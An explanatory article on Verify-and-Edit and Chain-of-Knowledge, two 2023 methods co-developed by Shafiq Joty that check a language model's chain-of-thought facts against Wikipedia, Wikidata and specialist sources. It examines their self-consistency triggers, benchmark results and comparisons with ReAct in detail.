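# Shafiq Joty's work on factual accuracy in language models: Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge

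## What hallucination is and how a model's reasoning can be checked against sources

Shafiq Joty is a computer scientist who works on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Joty is a senior research director at Salesforce AI Research in Palo Alto and a tenured associate professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, on leave from the university since August 2022. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and in 2023 Joty co-developed two methods for catching some of these errors. Both take the reasoning a model writes out before answering, check its facts against an outside source, correct the errors found and have the model answer again.

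Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verify-and-Edit*, presented the first method, which draws on Wikipedia or Google. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Knowledge*, followed with a method that corrects one step at a time and can also consult databases, tables and specialist sources. (Two unrelated papers, one by Wang and colleagues from 2023 and one by Zhang and colleagues from 2024, also use the name Chain-of-Knowledge.)

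Joty's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025) lists Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge under "Factual chain of thought", among the projects that Joty leads. Joty is third of five authors on the Verify-and-Edit paper, where Ruochen Zhao and Xingxuan Li share first authorship. On the Chain-of-Knowledge paper, Joty is fifth of seven, and Li, Zhao and Yew Ken Chia share first authorship. Lidong Bing, then at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, is the last author on both.

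### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Li and colleagues use the word for the tendency of models to produce confident text that is factually wrong. Other researchers also apply it to a statement that contradicts, or isn't supported by, a document given to the model. An answer can have either fault without the other.

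Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, give a neat example. A user hands the model a document which states that the most recent Summer Olympics were in 2024 and took place on Mars, and asks where, according to the document, the 2024 Games took place. The model answers "Paris". That is true of the world, so the answer has factuality. It contradicts the document the user asked about, so it lacks faithfulness to context. Had the model answered "Mars", it would have been faithful and wrong. (Honesty is a further matter, since it concerns whether a model states what it internally represents as true.)

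Joty's two methods try to make a model's answers factual by making them faithful to a source. They give the model a passage from the source and rely on the model to follow it, which works as long as the passage is correct.

Bang and colleagues restrict the word "hallucination" to output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Suppose that in late 2024 someone asks a model about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model, whose training data end in September 2023, answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. The answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under their definition. A model that praises the novels on sale at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is hallucinating under any definition.

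The narrower definition of hallucination separates invention from missing knowledge because the two have different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces invention but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieving the missing fact does add knowledge. As an example of the trade-off in declining, Anthropic reports that one of its recent models, Mythos 5.1, declines factual questions less often than its predecessor when it has no sources to consult, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The broader definition, which includes outdated answers, is more useful for Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge because checking Wikipedia can correct an outdated answer about the Olympics.

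### How often current models get things wrong

The hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. On short questions with one indisputable answer, models with web access are nearly always correct. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5 with web search on SimpleQA, a well-known test of such questions. They designed their own benchmark to be harder. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many of them on obscure matters. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

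Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode averaged 53.8% without web search and 38.2% with it.

Outside the programming questions, these hallucination rates come from an automated judge that splits each response into single claims and checks them against the cited sources. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or does not support what the model attributes to it. A true statement with a bad citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rate measures unsupported claims and is only a rough measure of false ones. In a check on about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

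The models have also changed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were error-prone, so the result doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

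Web search roughly halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. The errors that remained are the benchmark's most relevant result for Joty's work. Often, the model had found a suitable source but attributed to it details that the source does not contain.

### Chain of thought and self-consistency

A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In the form both papers use, the prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer, and the model continues in the same pattern. Take a question from Li and colleagues: in what year was the Argentine actor who directed *El Tío Disparate* born? A model with a chain of thought first writes a sentence naming the director, then a sentence giving that person's year of birth, and then the answer. Li and colleagues call each such sentence a rationale. (Zhao and colleagues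 sometimes use the word for the whole chain.)

Writing out reasoning steps helps a model with some questions but not others. When Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT with three worked examples in the prompt, a chain of thought raised its score from 22.7% to 29.9% on HotpotQA, a set of questions much like the one about the film. On physics exam questions, the score fell from 44.3% to 41.9%. A plausible explanation is that the steps help a model combine facts it already has but cannot supply a fact it never learned.

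The chain also makes the model easier to check, because a wrong fact appears in its own sentence, where a program can find it and look it up. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the logic in the chains was generally sound even where the facts were wrong. Both methods rely on this observation, since replacing the facts would do little good if the logic were usually broken too.

Looking up every sentence of every answer would be slow and expensive, so both methods first estimate which answers are doubtful using self-consistency, a technique that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model answers the same question several times (five in both papers), with its choice of words made partly random, and the program counts how many of the final answers agree. Zhao and colleagues treat an answer as uncertain if the most common one appears fewer than ⌈*n*/2⌉ times in *n* samples (half of *n*, rounded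 up), which means fewer than three times in five.

Suppose the five answers to the film question are 1941, 1941, 1925, 1941 and 1938. Three of the five agree, which is a majority, so the method keeps 1941 without consulting any source. If the answers are instead 1941, 1925, 1938, 1925 and 1941, no year has a majority, so the method checks the question.

This assumes that a model tends to give the same answer each time when it has learned a fact well, and different answers when it is guessing. When Zhao and colleagues plotted agreement for their HotpotQA questions, most wrong answers had low agreement, and right answers tended to have high agreement. But a model can also make the same mistake every time. If four of the five chains name the same wrong director, the answers will agree and the error won't be checked.

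### Retrieval, and ReAct as the rival method

Retrieval means fetching text or data from an outside source and giving it to the model along with the question. It is attractive because, as Li and colleagues note, the facts stored in a trained model are difficult to update or control, whereas a web page or database is easy to edit.

The simplest version searches for the question itself and pastes the results into the prompt. Zhao and colleagues credit Lazaridou and colleagues with trying this using Google in 2022, and argue that it may fail on complex questions because it doesn't use the model's ability to reason. In the film question, the birth date is on the director's page, but the question doesn't name the director, so finding that page requires first working out who the director is.

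Self-ask and least-to-most prompting, both from 2022, get a model to break a hard question into easier ones and answer them in turn. Zhao and colleagues point out that the answers to the easier questions still come from the model's own memory, so factual errors in that memory go uncorrected.

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022, combined reasoning with search, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as the work most comparable to theirs. A model using ReAct writes a thought about what information it needs, searches Wikipedia, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it can answer. In Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge, the model instead finishes a first attempt from memory and consults outside sources only if its answers disagree with one another.

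Joty and colleagues make two criticisms of ReAct. Zhao and colleagues say it needs a much longer prompt to teach the model the format, and that its output reads less naturally. Li and colleagues raise a more serious problem: ReAct leaves earlier mistakes in the prompt, where they can cause errors in every later step. They criticize Verify-and-Edit for much the same reason.

The accuracy of Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge is hard to compare with ReAct's because the methods were tested on different models. ReAct's published results came from PaLM, a Google model that Zhao and colleagues could not use, so both papers took ReAct's scores from the original publication and ran their own methods on OpenAI models. To make the comparison fairer, both papers compare how much each method gained over self-consistency alone. This removes some of the difference between the models, but how much a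 model gains from a search may also depend on how strong it is.

### The two test sets

Both papers report results on HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA's questions are multi-hop, meaning that answering them requires combining two or more facts, as with the film and its director. Li and colleagues score the answers by exact match, the share that are identical to the reference answer, so a correct answer in slightly different words can count as wrong.

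In FEVER, the model must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it. Because there are only three labels, agreement between samples is less informative than on HotpotQA. Five random guesses among three labels produce a majority about 63% of the time, but four or more matching guesses only about 14% of the time. Li and colleagues found that agreement on FEVER was always high, so they raised the threshold there, and their method leaves an answer unchanged only if at least four of the five samples agree.

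Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, even on tests with the same name. Zhao and colleagues used a deliberately hard subset of HotpotQA, which Ye and Durrett had chosen to balance their own model's right and wrong predictions. For FEVER, Zhao and colleagues made a similar subset, balancing claims that GPT-3 had judged correctly and incorrectly using a chain of thought. The starting score on that subset is therefore about one half by design and does not measure how often GPT-3 errs on FEVER as a whole.

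Both test sets are also based on Wikipedia, one of the sources the methods search, so the needed fact is nearly always available. Facts are often missing from the sources outside such tests, and Fan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models hallucinated more about people and things without a Wikipedia page.

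## Verify-and-Edit: correcting doubtful reasoning with retrieved facts

Verify-and-Edit needs no training. It consists of a few prompts to an ordinary language model, with a search partway through. Zhao and colleagues presented it in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### How the method edits a chain

One HotpotQA question asks how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and Her Merry Men* has written. The model answers five times, writing a chain of thought each time. If three or more answers agree, the method returns the majority answer and stops. Otherwise it takes the chain behind the leading answer and starts editing. (Strictly, the program doesn't count votes. It weights each answer by how probable the model found the chain that led to it, and sets the threshold to imitate a majority vote.)

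For the sitcom question, the chain had two sentences. One correctly named the writer as Tony Robinson, and the other claimed that Robinson had written seven children's books. The method takes each sentence through the same steps:

1. The model reads the original question and the sentence, and writes a question that would check the sentence. Here it wrote "How many children's books has Tony Robinson written?"
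2. A search looks for text that answers the checking question. Google returned a sentence giving the number as 16.
3. The model reads the retrieved text and answers the checking question in a full sentence.
4. The new sentence replaces the old one in the chain.

After every sentence has gone through these steps, the model receives the original question again with the edited chain and generates a new answer. Here, the answer was 16, which is correct.

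Despite its name, Verify-and-Edit never checks whether an individual sentence is true. It replaces every sentence in a doubtful chain, including the correct ones. A correct sentence survives only if the search and the model reproduce it, as they did with Robinson's name. If the search returns irrelevant text, the replacement can be worse than the original.

Zhao and colleagues have the model answer a question about the retrieved passage, which gives a short sentence for the chain, like one the model would have written itself. An earlier method, Selection-Inference, inserts the retrieved text directly. They decided against this because retrieved passages tend to be long and full of irrelevant detail.

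### Searching with a question instead of a claim

Suppose someone asks who is married to the US president born on 4 August 1961 (Barack Obama), and the model writes "the US president born on 4 August 1961 is John Kennedy". Searching for this sentence to check it is likely to return pages about Kennedy, because the sentence names him and he was president on that date.

Turning the sentence into a question doesn't always help. "When is John Kennedy's birthday?" would expose the mistake, but the answer wouldn't identify the president the user asked about. "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?" is more useful because it leaves out the doubtful name and asks for the fact needed to answer the original question. The prompt includes the original question alongside the sentence, plus two worked examples, to steer the model towards questions like this.

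This works less well when a sentence builds on an earlier mistake. Another HotpotQA question asks which show, other than *Hello Ross*, the comedian Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016. The model named *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon* and added that this is a talk show hosted by Fallon. To check the first claim, it searched Google, which returned a description of *Chelsea Does*, a documentary series that Netflix released that month, and the model corrected the sentence. To check the second, it asked "What talk show is hosted by Jimmy Fallon?" and the search confirmed that it was *The Tonight Show*. The edited chain therefore ended with a true statement about a programme that was no longer relevant to the question.

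The model correctly answered *Chelsea Does* despite the stray sentence. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to have the model reason over the whole edited chain instead of just swapping facts. That seems right, but this case was easy because the corrected sentence already contained the answer. If the question had asked who directed the show, the check would still have been about Fallon's programme, and the chain would have lacked the fact it needed. Errors that carry over from one sentence to the next are among the problems Chain-of-Knowledge addresses.

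In another published example, answering a second time may have helped more than the new facts. The question asks which brand's comic character inspired a song on the band Suicide's 1977 album. In the original chain, the model attributed the song to "the Marvel Comics character Spider-Man", and it answered Spider-Man. The edited chain contained the right character, Ghost Rider, and the model answered "Marvel Comics", but that brand was already in the original chain. Part of the method's measured gain may therefore come from a second attempt at answering. A run that repeated the final step without new evidence would separate the two effects, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

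### Results with GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 and the strongest model available to them at the time. Besides HotpotQA and FEVER, they used 2WikiMultihop, another set of multi-hop questions, which draws on Wikipedia's companion database, Wikidata. They compared four sources of evidence: Wikipedia's search, Google, the paragraphs supplied with the two multi-hop sets, and DrQA, an older question-answering program that they used only to find passages. The scores below are exact match for the multi-hop questions and accuracy for FEVER.

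| Method and source | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihop | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 31.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Self-consistency | 31.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Verify-and-Edit, Wikipedia | 35.7% | 33.1% | 53.6% |
| Verify-and-Edit, DrQA | 36.0% | 31.1% | 53.3% |
| Verify-and-Edit, Google | 37.7% | 33.6% | 53.9% |
| Verify-and-Edit, supplied paragraphs | 56.8% | 37.2% | – |

The supplied paragraphs stand in for a nearly perfect search. On HotpotQA, there are two paragraphs with the needed facts and two distracting ones, all trimmed to the relevant sentences. Switching from Google to these paragraphs added 19.1 points, about three times what Google had added to self-consistency, so finding the right text was a large part of the difficulty. On 2WikiMultihop, the switch added only 3.6 points, and the model still got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong.

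The gain on FEVER was small. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the claims needing less multi-step reasoning. Another likely reason is that sampled answers agree more often on FEVER, so fewer are doubtful enough to trigger a search.

It matters how many questions lie behind the HotpotQA percentages, and the number given in the appendix, 250, cannot be right. With 250 questions, each one is worth 0.4 points, so a method could score 35.6% or 36.0% but never 35.7%, and 37.7% is impossible for the same reason. The scores do fit 308 questions, which is the number that Li and colleagues list for HotpotQA in their own paper:

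- self-consistency: 96/308 = 31.2%
- Wikipedia: 110/308 = 35.7%
- Google: 116/308 = 37.7%
- supplied paragraphs: 175/308 = 56.8%

So the gain with Google was 20 questions, and Google's six-question lead over Wikipedia could easily be luck. The margin of error on the 20 is hard to estimate without knowing how many answers the edits corrected and how many they made wrong. The 2WikiMultihop result is firmer, since the gain with Google was 59 questions out of 1,000.

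The HotpotQA gain also shrank on a newer model. When Li and colleagues reran Verify-and-Edit on ChatGPT with six worked examples, it raised the score from 33.4% to 34.4%, or about three more correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether editing made the reasoning itself more accurate. They showed two volunteers, both PhD students in language processing, the original and edited chains for 50 HotpotQA questions in random order, and asked which was more factually consistent. The volunteers chose the edited chain 53% of the time and the original 17%, and called the rest ties. They agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

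The volunteers reported surprisingly few ties. Zhao and colleagues state that the method edits about 40% of answers. An unedited chain is identical to the original, so a random sample should have produced at least 60% ties, twice the share the volunteers reported. Either the volunteers saw mostly questions with edited chains, or edits were much more common on HotpotQA than 40%. If they saw mostly edited chains, the study supports the claim that editing improves doubtful chains but overstates the improvement across all questions.

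### The comparison with ReAct

The paper's introduction claims a "3.8x accuracy improvement" over similar methods on HotpotQA. This is a ratio of gains, not of accuracies. Verify-and-Edit with Google gained 6.5 points over self-consistency, while the largest gain that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reported in *ReAct* over their own self-consistency baseline was 1.7 points.

The two gains come from different models, samples of questions and sources. ReAct searched only Wikipedia, with a deliberately simple tool that returned the first five sentences of a page. With Wikipedia as its source, Verify-and-Edit gained 4.5 points, which lowers the ratio between the two gains to 2.6.

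The baselines differ too. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains per question, and voting among them raised PaLM's score from 29.4% to 33.4%. Zhao and colleagues sampled five, and voting slightly lowered GPT-3's score. Compared with a single chain of thought, ReAct's best version gained 5.7 points, and Verify-and-Edit gained 5.9 with Google or 3.9 with Wikipedia. This comparison isn't fair either, because ReAct's gain includes the benefit of voting among 21 chains, but little of the 3.8-point difference remains.

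On FEVER the order is reversed. ReAct's best version gained 4.2 points over self-consistency and Verify-and-Edit's best gained 1.9, so the same arithmetic would make ReAct 2.2 times better. That version of ReAct also decided when to search in almost the same way as Verify-and-Edit. It started with self-consistency and searched only when the most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the samples. Verify-and-Edit added the step of editing a finished reasoning chain.

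The case that Verify-and-Edit costs less than ReAct is stronger. Editing one FEVER claim cost $0.014, against $0.017 with ReAct, because the prompts are shorter. Verify-and-Edit saves more money by skipping cases where the model's answers already agree. Li and colleagues later reported that on HotpotQA, Verify-and-Edit used 630 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and ReAct used 1,638.

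### Confident errors

If the method edits about 40% of answers, this saving leaves the other 60% unchecked, and any mistake the model makes consistently will reach the user.

The HotpotQA scores give a rough idea of how many such mistakes there could be. With self-consistency alone, 68.8% of the answers were marked wrong. If the 40% figure holds for that test, at most 40% of the answers were both wrong and edited, so at least 28.8% were marked wrong and never checked. Some of these would be correct answers that exact match rejects for their wording. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of PaLM's chain-of-thought failures by hand and attributed 28% of them to this. The rest would be real mistakes that retrieval had no chance to correct.

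Zhao and colleagues tried different thresholds on HotpotQA and found that checking more answers raised accuracy until the threshold reached about three out of five, then lowered it. They argue that answers above that level are mostly correct already, so further edits mainly disturb good reasoning with noise from the search. This happens because the method rewrites every sentence, including correct ones. The best threshold therefore depends on how noisy the edits are. A better search, or a step that left correct sentences alone, would probably make it worthwhile to check more answers.

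Outdated knowledge is where the trigger is weakest. If a model gives the out-of-date Olympics answer all five times, Verify-and-Edit never looks at Wikipedia.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, while developing a related method, EditCoT. They used MQuAKE-CF-3k, a set of multi-hop questions that each have one to four real facts replaced with invented ones, so what the model has learned counts as outdated. Self-consistency triggered an edit in only 37% of cases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's high confidence in its outdated information.

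EditCoT's own trigger fired in 95% of cases. The method uses each step of the chain to search a store of updated facts, then has the model classify each retrieved fact as contradicting, supporting or irrelevant to the chain. If any fact contradicts the chain, a specially trained editor rewrites the whole chain, and the process repeats until no contradictions remain or it reaches a limit.

The 95% is hard to interpret on its own because every question in the set involved a changed fact, so a trigger that always fired would have scored 100%. A separate test gives some idea of the harm from unnecessary edits. On questions that the updates should not have affected, EditCoT lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 59.7%, whereas adding retrieved text to the prompt lowered it to 34.3%. Comparing the chain with evidence therefore looks like a much better way to catch outdated knowledge than comparing the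 model with itself, though it requires a search for every question.

### Does agreement still indicate correctness?

Zhao and colleagues tested Verify-and-Edit on a model from 2022. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the mistakes they still make are harder to find by sampling.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence to Joty's setting in *Too Consistent to Detect*, which used trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question the model had got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors did not, and in some cases they became slightly more common.

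Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are partly a result of how the errors were defined, since the team had selected ones on which the samples agreed. The finding about size is more worrying, because it means that a trigger like Verify-and-Edit's would miss a growing share of a model's mistakes.

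Training models to reason at length may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user would be better off with reasoning on, but disagreement between samples would be a poorer guide to the remaining errors.

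Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the science cases, and was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller model in the family, prompted to write out a chain of thought, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases, so the problem varies with the model and the prompt. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar range for the same family, with high-agreement answers correct between 42% and 83% of the time.

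On some tests, sampling more answers makes little difference. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had eight reasoning models answer questions from a US law school admission test five times each, and found that taking the majority answer had no meaningful effect on their scores. The strongest models made few errors that voting could correct, since GPT-5 got 98.7% right with a single answer. The test also measures reasoning more than knowledge, so the result may not apply to obscure factual questions.

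A different model may be better at detecting doubtful answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and their detector improved when they added signals from a second model. But different models' errors are only partly independent. In an exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models, Ding found that the smaller ones chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

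## Chain-of-Knowledge: correcting each step from several kinds of source

Chain-of-Knowledge keeps the outline of Verify-and-Edit. It samples five chains of thought, edits only when their answers disagree, and has the model answer again from the edited chain. Li and colleagues, who presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, changed the editing step to fix three faults they saw in earlier methods.

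One fault is that those methods consult the same source for every question. Wikipedia may be fine for finding a film's director but poor for answering a medical exam question. They also use databases badly. A database can return a single fact instead of a page of text, but only if queried in a formal language, and language models learn mostly from ordinary sentences. The third fault is that errors carry over from one step to the next.

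The film question from earlier shows how errors carry over. Suppose a model writes that Fernando Birri directed *El Tío Disparate* and that Birri was born in 1925. The director was Palito Ortega, born in 1941. Verify-and-Edit can correct the first sentence, but it checks the second one separately. That sentence is still about Birri, so the search is likely to confirm 1925. The edited chain would then name Ortega as the director but give Birri's year of birth, and a model reading it could easily answer 1925.

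### The film question, step by step

In the first stage, the model writes its five chains and chooses which domains of knowledge the question needs: factual, medical, physics or biology. The film question is factual. A question can need more than one domain, as when it asks who proposed the theory that explains the tides. Li and colleagues compared the model's choices with their own for 50 questions per domain, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen domains, was above 94% in all four.

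If no answer has a majority, the second stage corrects the chain one sentence at a time:

1. The program looks up the first sentence, about Birri directing the film, in the sources for the chosen domain. Here these include Wikidata and Wikipedia.
2. The model receives the sentence and the retrieved facts, with a warning that the sentence may contain errors. It rewrites the sentence to name Ortega.
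3. The model receives the question again, followed only by the corrected first sentence, and writes a new second sentence. This one is about Ortega's birth.
4. The program looks up the new sentence, and the model corrects it if, say, it has misremembered the year.

In the last stage, the model reads the question and both corrected sentences and completes the words "The answer is", ideally with 1941.

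The correction prompt also lets the model leave a correct sentence unchanged. One of its two worked examples shows a sentence that already agrees with the evidence and stays as it was. Verify-and-Edit does not compare the sentence with the evidence in this way.

### Writing queries for each source

Wikidata stores facts as labelled links between items. The item for the footballer Souleymane Sané, for example, has a link labelled "child" to the item for Leroy Sané. To check a sentence about Sané's son, Chain-of-Knowledge writes a query in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language:

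`SELECT ?answer WHERE { wd:/Souleymane Sané/ wdt:/child/ ?answer . }`

Here `wd:` marks an item, `wdt:` marks a type of link, and `?answer` is the blank that the database fills. Wikidata identifies items and links by number, so the program replaces the names with numbers before running the query. It then puts the result, "Leroy Sané", into a sentence for the model to read.

ChatGPT wrote these queries with only 8.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 19,010 questions paired with correct queries. They also showed it deliberately wrong queries, such as one that called Delta Air Lines "Delta Airlines". The resulting model reached 41.1% accuracy on 4,779 test questions. For SQL, the language used to search tables, ChatGPT did better than a fine-tuned Llama (57.1% versus 38.6%), so Chain-of-Knowledge uses ChatGPT there.

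Even after fine-tuning, most SPARQL queries failed the test. Some of them may have worked anyway, because the scoring compares each query with a reference query, and different queries can return the same fact. The test also used complex questions, while a single sentence in a chain is usually simpler. However, the model was fine-tuned on questions, and in Chain-of-Knowledge it has to work from statements.

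The program can still correct a step when a query fails, because it also searches Wikipedia. For questions about tables, the model receives the whole table along with the query result, in case the query was wrong.

For medicine, the specialist sources are a set of flashcards and UpToDate, a reference site for doctors. Another fine-tuned Llama writes a sentence of relevant medical knowledge, and the program finds the flashcard closest to it in meaning. The model's sentence may be wrong, but only the text of the card goes into the correction. Li and colleagues argue that this ensures the evidence is correct, but it may still be irrelevant, because the program returns the closest card even when the match is poor.

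### Results with ChatGPT

These scores are for ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with three worked examples in the prompt. MedMCQA consists of multiple-choice medical questions, and the physics and biology questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

| Test | Questions | Direct answer | Self-consistency | Verify-and-Edit | Chain-of-Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 308 | 22.7% | 30.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
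| FEVER | 1,000 | 51.8% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| MedMCQA | 146 | 61.6% | 60.3% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Physics | 253 | 44.3% | 42.7% | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Biology | 454 | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 83.0% |

Chain-of-Knowledge beat Verify-and-Edit on all five tests, with both three and six examples in the prompt, but most of the leads were small. With three examples, it got 7 more questions right on HotpotQA, 4 more on MedMCQA and 5 more in biology, and any one of these leads could be luck. With six, the HotpotQA lead fell to 3 questions, while the leads on MedMCQA and in biology grew to 9 and 25. The method's consistent lead is more persuasive than any single result, although both sets of runs used the same questions.

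The FEVER result is the most reliable. Only 127 of the 1,000 claims had enough disagreement to trigger editing, so Chain-of-Knowledge's 28-claim lead over Verify-and-Edit should come entirely from those claims. Chain-of-Knowledge got 35 more claims right than self-consistency, and Verify-and-Edit got 7 more.

On HotpotQA, with six examples, the method edited 86 answers for a net gain of only 6. This is surprising because HotpotQA's multi-hop questions should benefit most from correcting steps in order. Part of the reason may be that exact-match scoring is stricter than FEVER's three labels.

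On FEVER, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from three to six lowered Chain-of-Knowledge's score from 63.4% to 58.5%, below what self-consistency alone achieved with three. Li and colleagues suggest that FEVER needs little reasoning, so extra guidance on how to reason mostly adds noise.

On physics questions, ChatGPT scored lower when it wrote out a chain of thought than when asked for the answer directly, and Verify-and-Edit lowered the score further. Chain-of-Knowledge recovered the loss, but it produced only three more correct answers than asking directly.

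Chain-of-Knowledge has only a small lead over ReAct on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues report that it gained 2.0 points over self-consistency, compared with 0.8 for ReAct, but the 0.8 comes from the version of ReAct that did best on FEVER. The version that did best on HotpotQA gained 1.7 points, which leaves a difference of 0.3 points, or about one question in 308. On FEVER, Chain-of-Knowledge gained 3.5 points, less than ReAct.

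### Working in sequence and adding sources

Chain-of-Knowledge differs from Verify-and-Edit in the order of its corrections and the range of its sources. Li and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes.

On HotpotQA, the researchers tested a version of Chain-of-Knowledge that corrected all the sentences in parallel. It scored 31.2%, answering two fewer questions correctly than Verify-and-Edit and nine fewer than the full method. The wider choice of sources therefore gave no advantage on this dataset without sequential correction.

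On MedMCQA, the sources mattered more. With flashcards alone, Chain-of-Knowledge scored 67.1%, one question behind Verify-and-Edit. Adding UpToDate raised the score to 69.2%, a gain of three questions, and adding the biology sources raised it to 70.5%, a gain of two more. The model had chosen biology as a second domain for 26 questions (17.8%), so two more correct answers is a reasonable gain, but a different sample of questions could easily have erased it.

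Neither experiment measures the effect of Wikidata separately from that of Wikipedia, so it's unclear whether the fine-tuned SPARQL generator, one of the most elaborate parts of the method, improved any answers.

### Accuracy of the corrected reasoning, and its cost

Li and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning itself became more accurate. They checked the HotpotQA chains with ProgramFC, an automatic fact-checker that compares claims with Wikipedia. The share of first sentences it judged correct rose from 54.3% with self-consistency to 66.3% with Chain-of-Knowledge, and the share of second sentences rose from 52.1% to 69.5%.

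Accuracy rose more for the second sentence than for the first, as one would expect if correcting the first sentence helps the model write the next. The second sentence was slightly less accurate than the first in the original chains and slightly more accurate in the corrected chains. The test somewhat favours the method because the fact-checker and many of the corrections rely on Wikipedia. Even so, about three in ten corrected sentences failed the check.

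For the human study, two volunteers compared chains for 100 questions from HotpotQA and FEVER. Chain-of-Knowledge had answered half of the questions correctly and half incorrectly. The volunteers could use Google and did not know which method had produced which chain.

| Final answer | Preferred Chain-of-Knowledge | Preferred self-consistency | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 4% | 28% |
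| Wrong | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| All | 56% | 14% | 30% |

The volunteers agreed moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, which is better than in the Verify-and-Edit study. As in that study, there are too few ties for a random sample of all questions, so the volunteers must have seen mostly edited chains. On the wrong answers, they preferred the original chain almost a quarter of the time, so editing sometimes made a chain less factual.

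Correcting in sequence uses slightly more tokens than correcting in parallel. Chain-of-Knowledge used 787 tokens per question on HotpotQA, a quarter more than Verify-and-Edit and less than half as many as ReAct. On FEVER it used 329, compared with 286 for Verify-and-Edit and 848 for ReAct. Li and colleagues counted only input tokens because they assumed that every method produces output of the same length. This probably understates Chain-of-Knowledge's relative token use, since it has to write queries and corrected sentences as well as an answer.

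Like Verify-and-Edit, Chain-of-Knowledge saves money by skipping confident answers, so it misses confident errors. In the HotpotQA runs with six examples, self-consistency got 205 answers wrong by exact match, and at least 119 never reached the correction stage.

### When the reasoning is right and the answer is wrong

Correct reasoning did not always produce a correct answer. One FEVER claim was that Anne Sullivan, who taught Helen Keller, was born in June 1866. The corrected chain gave the date as 14 April 1866 in both of its sentences, but ChatGPT still answered that the evidence supported the claim.

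Li and colleagues report two similar failures. ChatGPT supported a claim that the film *Practical Magic* was based on a French novel, although the chain described the novel's author as American. It also supported a claim that Saturn Corporation had no other names, although the chain contained the name Saturn LLC.

Such failures may be fairly common. In the human study, the volunteers thought 73% of the improved chains behind wrong answers should have led to a better answer. That is about 16 of the 50 wrong answers.

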